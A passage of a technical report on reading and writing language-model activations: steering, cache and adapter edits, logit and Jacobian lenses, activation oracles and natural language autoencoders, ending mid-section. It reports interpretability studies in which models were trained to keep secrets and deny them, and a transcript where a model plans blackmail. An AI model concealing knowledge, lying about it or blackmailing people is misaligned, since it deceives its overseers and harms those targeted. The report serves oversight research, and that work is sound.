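# Reading and Writing a Language Model's Hidden State While It Runs

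## What a hidden state is and where it can be read or changed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. To turn input into output, it computes with long lists of numbers that its users never see. Each list, called an *activation* or *hidden state*, belongs to one piece of the text at one stage of processing. Activations are worth reading because they can hold information that never reaches the output, and worth changing because they determine the output.

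In this report, reading means turning an activation into ordinary language, and a *reader* is any method that does this. Writing means turning ordinary language into a change to the model's computation, and a *writer* is any method that does that. A writer can change the activations, or the model's stored record of earlier text, or its *weights*, which are the numbers that training set and that stay the same from one input to the next. How long the change lasts depends on which of these the writer changes.

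### From text to vectors

A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each one an ID number. The model uses that number to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary (*Curved Inference*, 2025). The row is the token's starting vector. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

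The vector then goes through a stack of layers; GPT-3 had 96. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them on:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector after layer l, aₗ is the output of a component called attention, and mₗ is the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each token has its own running sum, called the *residual stream*. Layers only add to this stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later one cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Adding a vector from outside is the same operation that the layers perform.

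The MLP works on one token's vector alone. Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's residual stream, weight matrices produce three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. For token t, attention takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every token j up to and including t, converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

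oₜ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ vⱼ, where wₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √dₖ)

and dₖ is the length of a key. Each layer runs many such "heads" side by side and adds their results, after one more matrix multiplication, to token t's stream.

The model predicts the next token from h, the last token's vector after the final layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the next-token distribution as softmax(W·LN(h)). LN rescales the vector, the matrix W gives every vocabulary entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run from the embedding table to these probabilities is a *forward pass*.

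### One short generation, with three places to write

Suppose a user types "The capital of France is" to a model with 32 layers, and the tokeniser splits it into five tokens. In the first forward pass, all five go through the layers together. Every layer computes and stores a key and a value for every token, so each token ends up with 32 sets of keys and values. This store is the *attention cache*, or KV cache. The final vector for "is" yields the next token, "Paris". The residual-stream vectors are then no longer needed and can be discarded.

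In the second pass, only "Paris" goes through the layers. At each layer, the model computes the token's query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with six keys, five of which were already cached. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attention work for step t grows in proportion to t with caching, rather than t² if everything were recomputed. The model can reuse the cached entries because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change them. The entries stay correct as long as the preceding text and the weights used to compute them stay the same.

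A writer could change **the activation of one token at one layer**, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream of "France" just after layer 15 during the first pass. The edit is usually written h* = h + c·s, where h is the original activation, s is a steering vector (a direction that pushes the model towards some behaviour) and c sets the strength. It directly changes a single vector, which is discarded when the pass ends. The effects last longer because layers 16 to 32 compute the keys and values of "France" from the changed stream and store them in the cache, where "is", "Paris" and every later token can attend to them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes this as spreading vertically, through the remaining layers, and horizontally, into future tokens.

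*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test of what happens to an edit as it passes through the layers. The experimenters added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving every other change in place. If the model had quickly converted the edit into a different form, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, on a Qwen and a Llama model, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late, around blocks 22–24 in one model and 18–25 in the other. This suggests that the edits stayed in the stream more or less unchanged for most of the pass.

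Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the horizontal direction in *Latent Introspection*. They applied a concept vector to layers 21–42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it built the cache for the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked in a second turn whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the first turn was the same with and without the vector, so only the cache could carry a difference. When the prompt explained how such detection might work, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the explanation, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The effect of an activation edit can therefore persist after the edit is removed, but whether it shows in the output depends heavily on the text that follows.

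Editing the hidden state at just one or a few tokens can change a model's behaviour. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there, and compared this with steering every generated token across four models and five tasks. The short edits often kept much of the effect and did less damage to general ability. They also influenced how a model formatted its final answer to a mathematics problem after a stretch of reasoning. Here the generated text was free to vary, so an early edit could also have worked by changing the first few words, which then shaped the rest. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether it did.

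**The attention cache.** After the first pass a writer can alter the stored keys and values directly. Belitsky and colleagues do this once, at one token position, in every layer:

K* = K + cᵏSᵏ and V* = V + cᵛSᵛ

with S a stored difference between examples that show the wanted behaviour and examples that lack it. They argue that this avoids the compounding of repeated activation edits, since no layer will process the stored entries again. The argument holds for the entries themselves. New tokens still pass through all the layers, though, and pick up edited values in each one, so the effects can build up there. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) makes a similar one-time edit to the values alone, while building the cache. Either way the change lasts for as long as the server keeps that cache, which normally means for the rest of the conversation, and it touches no other conversation.

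Some newer models do not keep a separate entry for each token in every layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, 24 of the 32 attention layers use linear attention, which keeps one running state of fixed size instead (Loos and Eberle, 2026, *KV-Cache Patching*). Those layers have no separate entry for "France" to edit.

**The weights.** *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the LoRA adapter, which leaves a model's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. For GPT-3, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. If BA has been added into W₀, subtracting it restores the original weights.

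A weight edit applies to every token the model processes until someone removes it. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers, can load adapters without stopping the server, but its documentation warns that this is safe only in an isolated and fully trusted environment.

Removing the adapter does not always remove its effect. Loos and Eberle trained adapters for twelve behaviours in three models of up to 8 billion parameters, then let the unmodified model generate from a cache that the adapted model had computed. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over, but skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly did not. When the adapted model instead worked from the unmodified model's cache, the trained habits largely vanished, so loading an adapter in mid-conversation may not produce them. The habits evidently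 depended on how the adapted model processed the prompt, especially at a few positions such as the last prompt token. The pattern weakened with higher learning rates and with full fine-tuning, so it can't be assumed to hold for all weight edits.

### What "while it runs" means

The shortest time scale is within one forward pass. In an example from *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a program reads the activation after layer 12 and compares it with a stored direction that marks a certain kind of request. If the two are similar enough, the program adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 of the same pass. The read has to come from an earlier layer than the write, and the paper's compiler rejects programs that break this rule. There is very little time for these steps. In *LiveLoRA*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured about 21 milliseconds per generated token, all layers included,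 for a 3-billion-parameter model on a modern graphics processor. That is enough time for a dot product but not for a reader that writes a paragraph. Such a reader needs its own forward pass for every token of the description, so the model under study would have to wait.

The gap between two tokens is a natural place to stop generation. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that runs a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, during generation. When the model handles one request at a time, the software can end a request before the next token appears. In vLLM, which mixes tokens from many requests into each pass, at least one more token usually appears before the stop takes effect. Pausing for a slow probe delays every other request in the batch.

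Between turns the model is idle and the cache stays in memory. This leaves seconds or minutes to run a slow reader, edit the cache or load an adapter.

Hidden states are hard to read or change in ordinary serving software. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), the standard vLLM package offers no way to access or modify important internal states, and tools such as OrigaMI and Undercurrent exist to provide that access. It is also easy to make mistakes. Khatri points out that for Llama-family models, vLLM postpones one of the additions to the residual stream, so simply copying a layer's output captures the MLP's contribution instead of the running sum.

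### Prompting and restarting

The familiar way to change a model's behaviour is to prompt it. A prompt adds tokens that appear in the transcript and pass through every layer, leaving cache entries in each that later tokens attend to. An activation edit changes the vectors of tokens that are already there. A cache edit can change stored entries or add entries that correspond to no visible token. For example, *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a written reminder into extra keys and values and attaches them at a few selected layers, 5 out of 48 in one model.

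In a single attention head, modifying an existing token can have the same effect as adding a new one. Suppose a prompt token p would receive unnormalised attention weight aₚ and contribute value vₚ, while the last token n has weight aₙ and value vₙ. To get the same output without p, token n must have the combined weight aₙ + aₚ and the averaged value (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ)/(aₙ + aₚ). Zhu and Zhu prove that adding one vector to token n can achieve both, provided that some direction changes the token's attention score without changing its value. The match is exact only for the query it was built for and a family of related ones. For other queries, the error is at most proportional to their distance from that family. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, longer prompts were generally harder to match. The proof holds everything else in the layer fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting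 are equivalent across a whole model.

If someone changes an early word of the conversation, every later cache entry that depended on it is out of date. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) explains that vLLM labels each block of cache with a code computed from the block's own tokens, the preceding block's label and the identity of any adapter. Changing a word or adapter changes the labels from that point on, and the server recomputes any blocks it cannot find. A prompt survives this recomputation because it is part of the text, but an activation edit or a cache edit is lost unless someone applies it again or has saved the edited cache.

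Recomputing the cache after a weight change also takes time. Huang and colleagues measured 41 milliseconds for a conversation of about 2,000 tokens and 919 milliseconds for one of 32,700. Their own method updated the longer cache in 18 milliseconds by confining the adapter to the last layer, so the cache entries for lower layers remain valid. They did not test how much a model can usefully learn under that restriction. Greenewald and colleagues instead train adapters that act only on tokens after the adapter is activated. The earlier entries are then identical to those of the unmodified model and need no recomputing, which made one step of their test pipeline up to 35 times faster.

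### Numbers without a dictionary

We can know where to read and change a hidden state without knowing what its numbers mean. The embedding table ties vectors to tokens at the model's input, and the final matrix ties them to tokens at its output, but the layers in between have no such mapping. Elhage and colleagues show why with a thought experiment. Suppose we rotate the whole residual stream, so that every vector h becomes Rh, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. A matrix M that reads from the stream becomes MRᵀ, and MRᵀRh = Mh. The model behaves exactly as before although every individual number is different, so the architecture gives no particular meaning to, say, entry 1,207 of the vector.

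Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates do stand out in real models, and provisionally attributed this to a detail of Adam, a standard training algorithm. These coordinates still have no defined meaning. Many signals also have to share the same numbers, because halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

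To translate between activations and text, one must therefore find meaningful directions by experiment, for instance by comparing activations from contrasting texts, or train a model to translate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which learn jointly to translate activations into text and text back into activations.

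## How activations are turned into words

A model uses a fixed matrix at its output to convert vectors into words. The simplest way to read an activation from the middle of the model is to apply that same matrix to it, which gives a list of single tokens. More expressive methods use a language model that takes the activation as part of its input and writes phrases or whole answers about it. But a language model can write a plausible answer without using the activation at all.

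### Single words: the logit lens

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a token's residual-stream vector hₗ after layer l, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's last two steps straight away:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W·LN(hₗ))

LN and W are the rescaling step and output matrix the model uses for its final prediction. The method therefore requires no additional training, and each reading takes little more computation than one matrix multiplication.

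*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests the lens on a two-step question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars". In the upper layers, the lens listed "Mars" and later "red". Below layer 58, it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The formula assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is not true in the earlier layers.

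A variant called the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, fitted so that the output matches the model's final prediction. It matches that prediction too closely to be useful here, listing "red" from layer 38 onwards and crowding out the intermediate step. The Jacobian lens instead corrects for the average effect an activation has on later output. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked that word highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a large one on four, and the tuned lens came last.

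A word's appearance on the list is weak evidence of what the model will do with it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

The restriction to single tokens applies at every layer, because W has one row per vocabulary entry. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", for which the lens scores "bug" above "insect". Every sense of "bug" shares one row, so the score cannot separate the software sense from the others. A concept that takes several tokens has no row. In a transcript where a model plans blackmail, the Jacobian lens, which also relies on W, showed only the fragment "black". For "photosynthesis", it showed at best "phot".

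### Letting the untrained model describe an activation

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, removed the restriction to single tokens. Both insert an activation into a second prompt in place of a placeholder, and the unmodified model then describes it in text of any length. Their weakness is that the model was not trained to interpret such an input. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites later experiments in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the inserted activation. Both methods now serve mostly as baselines for models trained to read activations.

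### Training on activations whose content is known

Training a reader requires activations paired with correct descriptions, which nobody can write by looking at the numbers. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) avoids this problem by using a system prompt to tell an assistant how to behave, for instance to talk like a pirate. The assistant then has a conversation with a user. The trainers save activations from the conversation and pair them with questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", which they can answer because they know the instruction. Some examples use only activations from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, so the reader never receives the instruction's activations and must infer the instruction from its effects on the activations of later tokens.

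The first readers of this kind had narrow jobs, such as describing a system prompt or the model's beliefs about its user. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether more varied training would produce a general one. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, with a LoRA adapter that teaches it to answer questions about activations. Its training set had about a million examples:

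- 64,000 came from the LatentQA data.
- 336,000 were yes/no questions made from seven existing classification sets, for example whether a film review is positive, whether a statement is true, or which tense a sentence is in.
- 600,000 asked the oracle to write the tokens that came just before or just after a stretch of web text or chat, given only activations from that stretch. The text supplies the answer, so this task needs no labelling. The oracle cannot solve it by naming the tokens whose activations it received, because those never overlap with the tokens it has to predict.

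About half of the training examples contained a single activation, and the rest contained a sequence of activations. The activations came from layers 25%, 50% or 75% of the way up the model. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion.

To ask a question, the user writes a prompt that gives the layer number, then one placeholder token per activation (an ordinary question mark), then the question. The oracle processes this like any other text for its first two layers. At that point the software changes the residual stream at each placeholder:

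h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's own activation and v is the activation to interpret. Dividing v by its length discards that length and keeps only the direction. Multiplying by ‖h‖ then makes the added vector exactly as long as h, which is an injection strength of 1. Activations from different layers vary greatly in length, and with this rule the oracle works on all of them without further adjustment.

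The original LatentQA method replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations at the placeholders grew uncontrollably during training. At the injection point, they were 20 times too long after the first layer and 100,000 times too long after the second. Adding v to h instead solved the problem. On the 70-billion-parameter model, injecting after the first layer rather than the second lowered scores by 1 to 11%.

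### What the oracles recovered

The main tests concerned secrets that a model had learned to keep. The oracles had been trained only on activations from unmodified models, so they also had to interpret activations from a model whose weights had changed.

In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints for a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. The experimenters demanded the word, and the model gave a harmless reply. The oracle then received the prompt's activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time. The best earlier method that looks inside the model, which was built on the logit lens, was right 4% of the time. In another test, a Llama model secretly followed instructions it had received in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instructions 59% of the time, against 52% for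 the best earlier method of this kind. The oracle also did better than these earlier methods on models that had learned the user's gender and denied knowing it.

These comparisons favour the oracle because Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions per test and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. They also handicap it, because the earlier methods were pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task. Another method, which didn't use the target model's internals, prefilled a user message with words like "The secret is" and let the model complete it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests and did worse on the third.

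An oracle could also succeed by *text inversion*, reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from the reconstructed text. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food or sport, which the prompt did not contain. Accuracy on the three open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the extra training data made no clear difference. It is unclear how much higher a perfect oracle would score, because the activations may not reliably encode the facts. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but fell to near chance on yes/no versions.

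The oracles could also describe what fine-tuning had changed. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on a harmless request for a joke, and gave the oracle the difference. A second AI system used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the training had been about. Its guesses averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed about 100 trial runs to tune. A score of 2 means the guess named roughly the right topic but did not identify anything wrong with the advice. The injection rule may matter here because it scales a small difference up to the same length as a large one.

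Both the variety and the amount of training data mattered. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, replacing many of the labelled questions with text prediction improved most scores, and increasing the total to a million examples improved them further. Training on LatentQA data alone matched the best earlier internal methods on the three secret-keeping tests, but the result was sensitive to the learning rate. On the gender test, accuracy fell from 91% at the best learning rate to 65% at the second best.

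### Changing the recipe

Users soon found that oracles gave vague answers and invented details, as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) documented. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers don't indicate how certain they are. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traced part of these problems to the training data. Many LatentQA questions are about details of a long system prompt. The activations may not contain those details, so training on these questions rewards guessing.

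They used another language model to write new questions from the target model's reasoning. It split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations, for instance because they already encoded the model's next step. They also replaced the web text in the prediction task with the target model's own output (on-policy data), and fed activations from higher layers and from several layers at once into the oracle. Their benchmark, AObench, combines eleven tasks and adjusts scores for chance.

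| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| Original with the new questions | 0.310 |
| Original with on-policy text for prediction | 0.274 |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | about 0.025 higher |
| Layers 21 to 25 together | about 0.05 higher |
| All changes, with doubled injection strength | 0.435 |

Doubling the injection strength barely changed the overall score, but raised it from 79% to 85% on the tasks that penalise invented or wrong details. Bauer and colleagues suspect that a language model usually spreads its attention over many tokens and rarely has to get a whole answer from one. The geometry is consistent with this, since doubling the strength raises v's share of the squared length of h' from half to four fifths if v and h are at right angles.

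The original oracle also did better with activations from more positions. In one task, it had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 positions to match an ordinary copy of the model that read the text. It also invented fewer details when given more positions, but more positions provide more material for reconstructing the text, so a higher score does not show that the oracle reads anything deeper. In a cleaner task, the oracle receives activations of identical tokens that followed different earlier text, and is scored on whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. The new recipe improved results on this task too.

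Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal but the gains in usability substantial. Oracles they trained on single narrow tasks matched simple linear classifiers but never clearly beat them. An oracle's advantage is that people can ask it questions nobody prepared for. Repeating a question also helps. On a version of Taboo, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened in about a fifth of cases, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time.

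*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. More than a third of the oracle's training examples concern how the model represents its user. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a reader that first learns to reconstruct the source text from an activation, before it is given any questions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an oracle on one subject can make it miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not show that the activation lacks it.

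Natural language autoencoders learn only by reconstructing activations, without questions or labels. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared an autoencoder with a released oracle that was asked one generic question. Other models had to use the descriptions to pick the true account of an activation, and the oracle's descriptions helped them somewhat less than the autoencoder's did. The two kinds of description shared only a minority of their concepts.

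### Readers that produce phrases

An oracle's answer depends on the question it is asked. Another line of work extends the lens from tokens to phrases, still producing a ranked list without needing a question.

The Template Lens of Gurnee and colleagues does this for a fixed list of about 12,700 words. For each word w, a language model writes short passages that lead up to w without using it. The model under study reads them, and the experimenters average its activations at the final position to get μ_w. The word's direction at that layer is

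t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse plays down directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The dot product of t_w with an activation gives the word's score. In the examples above, this lens listed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full. On two-step questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, it did about equally well at every length, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as concepts got longer.

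Nobody can list every phrase in advance, so *Oracle Lens* generates them. It needs two trained models. The first, a reconstructor, learns to turn any phrase into a direction like the ones above, and training then freezes it. The second, the oracle, receives an activation and proposes a set of phrases p₁ … p_K. Reinforcement learning rewards it according to how well the phrases' directions r(pᵢ) add up to the activation:

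h ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ r(pᵢ), with every cᵢ ≥ 0

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling to give all directions equal weight. The remaining 69% may include much that the model never puts into words, as well as content that the oracle misses. Gurnee and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Oracle Lens produces less invented content than a natural language autoencoder. Their reason is that its reconstructor is frozen and its phrases combine only by addition, whereas the autoencoder's two halves can adapt to each other's errors.

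At an unremarkable token in an email's sign-off, Oracle Lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". On code with an unreported bug, it produced "delete keys while iterating". At most positions the phrases resembled a continuation of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar tokens they often commented on the situation. When the experimenters let the model continue writing from those positions, it continued the text normally, without the commentary.

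These are selected cases. *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) reports a small scored test from an open replication on Qwen3.6-27B. The model read short programs that ran incorrectly, without being asked a question. The test included only bugs that the model almost never mentioned unprompted but could explain when asked, and whose effects it could predict. Oracle Lens then read one activation from the end of the file ten times.

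In one program, a shop ships more stock than it has, so the program prints −2, although its code contains no negative number. The logit lens ranked "Negative" first. Nine of ten Oracle Lens readings conveyed the negative result, mostly as small negative numbers written like a programmer's comment, and one gave exactly "Expected: -2". On a corrected version of the program, the readings gave the right positive value. For this intermediate result, the logit lens already showed that the number was negative, and the Oracle Lens phrases added a rough size and a context.

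Oracle Lens had partial success with two other programs. In one, a negative quantity made an order's total negative. Six of ten readings gave a negative total, but with the wrong amount. In the other, a filter left an empty list and the program crashed. Four of ten readings pointed to the empty list, but none named the error. Oracle Lens missed a battery level of 104%, a fee charged to exactly the wrong customers, and all seven bugs that produced a wrong but ordinary-looking amount. No reading stated why any program went wrong. The replication may simply be weaker than the original. A public adapter for the same model, *Oracle Lens*, explains about 18% of the variance, while the phrase sets it was trained on explain 48%. Reinforcement learning raised another adapter, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, only from 12% to 15.5%.

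A third approach generates candidates first, then ranks them against the activation. Gong and colleagues' *Concept Lens* takes promising first tokens, such as "black", from a single-token lens and has the unmodified model complete them into concepts such as "black hole". It computes a direction for each candidate by placing it in a fixed prompt and averaging the activations of the neutral sentence that follows. It then ranks candidates and ordinary tokens together by how well they match the activation under study.

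The test consisted of 2,400 sentences to complete, each hinting at a multi-word concept without naming it. Averaged over five models, Concept Lens put the concept in its top ten at some middle layer for 36.6% of sentences when it started from the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% with a variant that works better in early layers. Template Lens reached 21.7%, largely because its list contained only a quarter of the concepts, even after Gong and colleagues tripled its length. Lengthening the list further has limited benefit, because the phrases nearest to a vector often share its general theme but miss the exact instance, according to *thinkies v3*, a collection of 1.58 million phrase directions for one model.

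Concept Lens has the advantage of reading the prompt as well as the activation, so some of its candidates could come from the text alone. But its ranking of them does depend on the activation. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and swapped in the activation from a paired sentence, the ranking shifted towards the paired concept. A model also may not represent the concept that a sentence hints at, so a method that misses the concept may still have read the activation correctly.

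Gong and colleagues also compared Concept Lens with the public Oracle Lens at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, giving both methods the same single activation from each sentence. Oracle Lens's output mentioned the concept in 2.2% of cases, and the outputs of the two versions of Concept Lens did so in 1.1% and 2.8%. Concepts in that model become readable mainly around layers 50 to 60, so the test is weak evidence about which method is better. Concept Lens takes far less compute to prepare. Given an existing single-token lens, it needs about 0.1 GPU-hours for 52 layers, while Gong and colleagues estimate that training Oracle Lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

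## Training a translator in both directions

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers, which nobody has for most activations. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) avoids this problem by using two models. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried information about the activation. Researchers can therefore score a description without knowing the correct one.

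Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, defines a good description as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this tests whether the text holds enough information, not whether it is true. If the verbalizer wrote "marching band" for every activation from a recipe, and the reconstructor learned to turn "marching band" into a recipe activation, the reconstruction would be as good as one from a true description, so other parts of the training have to keep the text meaningful.

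### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a complete copy. Its fixed prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short snippets, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, so the activation enters at the bottom of the network, like an ordinary word. In an activation oracle, it enters two layers higher. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time, up to about 500 tokens.

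Before inserting the activation, the software scales it to a fixed length α, much longer than a normal embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it, but they did not study this closely. The verbalizer is sensitive to α. Setting α to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer in question worked across several open models.

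The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after layer l, the layer the activation came from. It reads the description in a short prompt that presents the description as a text to summarise. The software then takes the last token's vector x at layer l and computes Ax + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are trained. Šekrst and Geld explain that this final step is necessary because x comes from a model that has just read a description, while the target comes from a model in the middle of the original text. The two kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space.

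For the comparison, the software rescales every activation to length 1. An NLA therefore learns to reproduce an activation's direction and ignores its length.

### One training step

For an activation h, let z be a description sampled from the verbalizer and R(z) the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. Training aims to minimise the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Each step starts with a batch of activations collected while the original model reads a large body of text. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.

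The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict an activation from its description, so the gradient of the error shows how to adjust each weight. This gradient does not reach the verbalizer, because the verbalizer outputs sampled words, and a small change to a weight does not make a word slightly different. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, which compares descriptions of the same activation and makes the better ones more likely. Because of this comparison, GRPO does not penalize a description for having an activation that is hard to describe.

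Each step updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and the verbalizer's reward is computed as if the reconstructor were fixed during that step. Over many steps, each adapts to the other.

Nothing in L requires readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, which gives the verbalizer the overall objective

−log ‖h − R(z)‖ − β·D(V‖V₀)

Here V is the verbalizer, V₀ is the verbalizer before reinforcement learning, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far V's next-word probabilities have moved from V₀'s. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. A description in strange language can still earn a higher reward if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

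Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B were far longer than the rest and produced enormous errors. The later rescaling to length 1 also prevents these errors, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. In informal tests without it, training converged more slowly, but the writing was better at the same reconstruction score.

### The warm start

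The penalty is useful only if V₀ already writes sensible descriptions. A plain copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of an embedding. In some early runs without preparation, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising, so a good score evidently did not require readable language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin with a *warm start*, a round of ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation of the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

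The prompt for the summaries asks Claude for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude noted that the name "Joseon" had to be completed, that the passage was in the style of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting would probably follow. Claude never saw the activation, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. The layout of the summaries persists through all later training.

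*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that suggests much of the content depends on these guesses. Researchers deliberately gave an NLA a warm start on implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard NLA, but a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Reinforcement learning had not repaired the bad start, because making the claims more plausible would have done little to increase the reward.

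Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, called *cycle-consistent activation oracles*. It also has a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a penalty on drifting language. Chalnev's version stays closer to activation oracles. The verbalizer and reconstructor are both LoRA adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the verbalizer adds the activation to the residual stream rather than replacing an embedding. The warm start uses about 50,000 questions about instructions and predictions of nearby tokens, so it does not depend on another model's guesses about hidden states.

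The outcome was still similar. Given a description, Chalnev's reconstructor picked the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But for a word problem in which Alice gave away apples, one description kept the structure of the event and got the details wrong, with Sarah giving away marbles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who learned of this work while writing their own paper, went on to train NLAs for much larger models and use them in safety audits.

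### Reading the reconstruction score

The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

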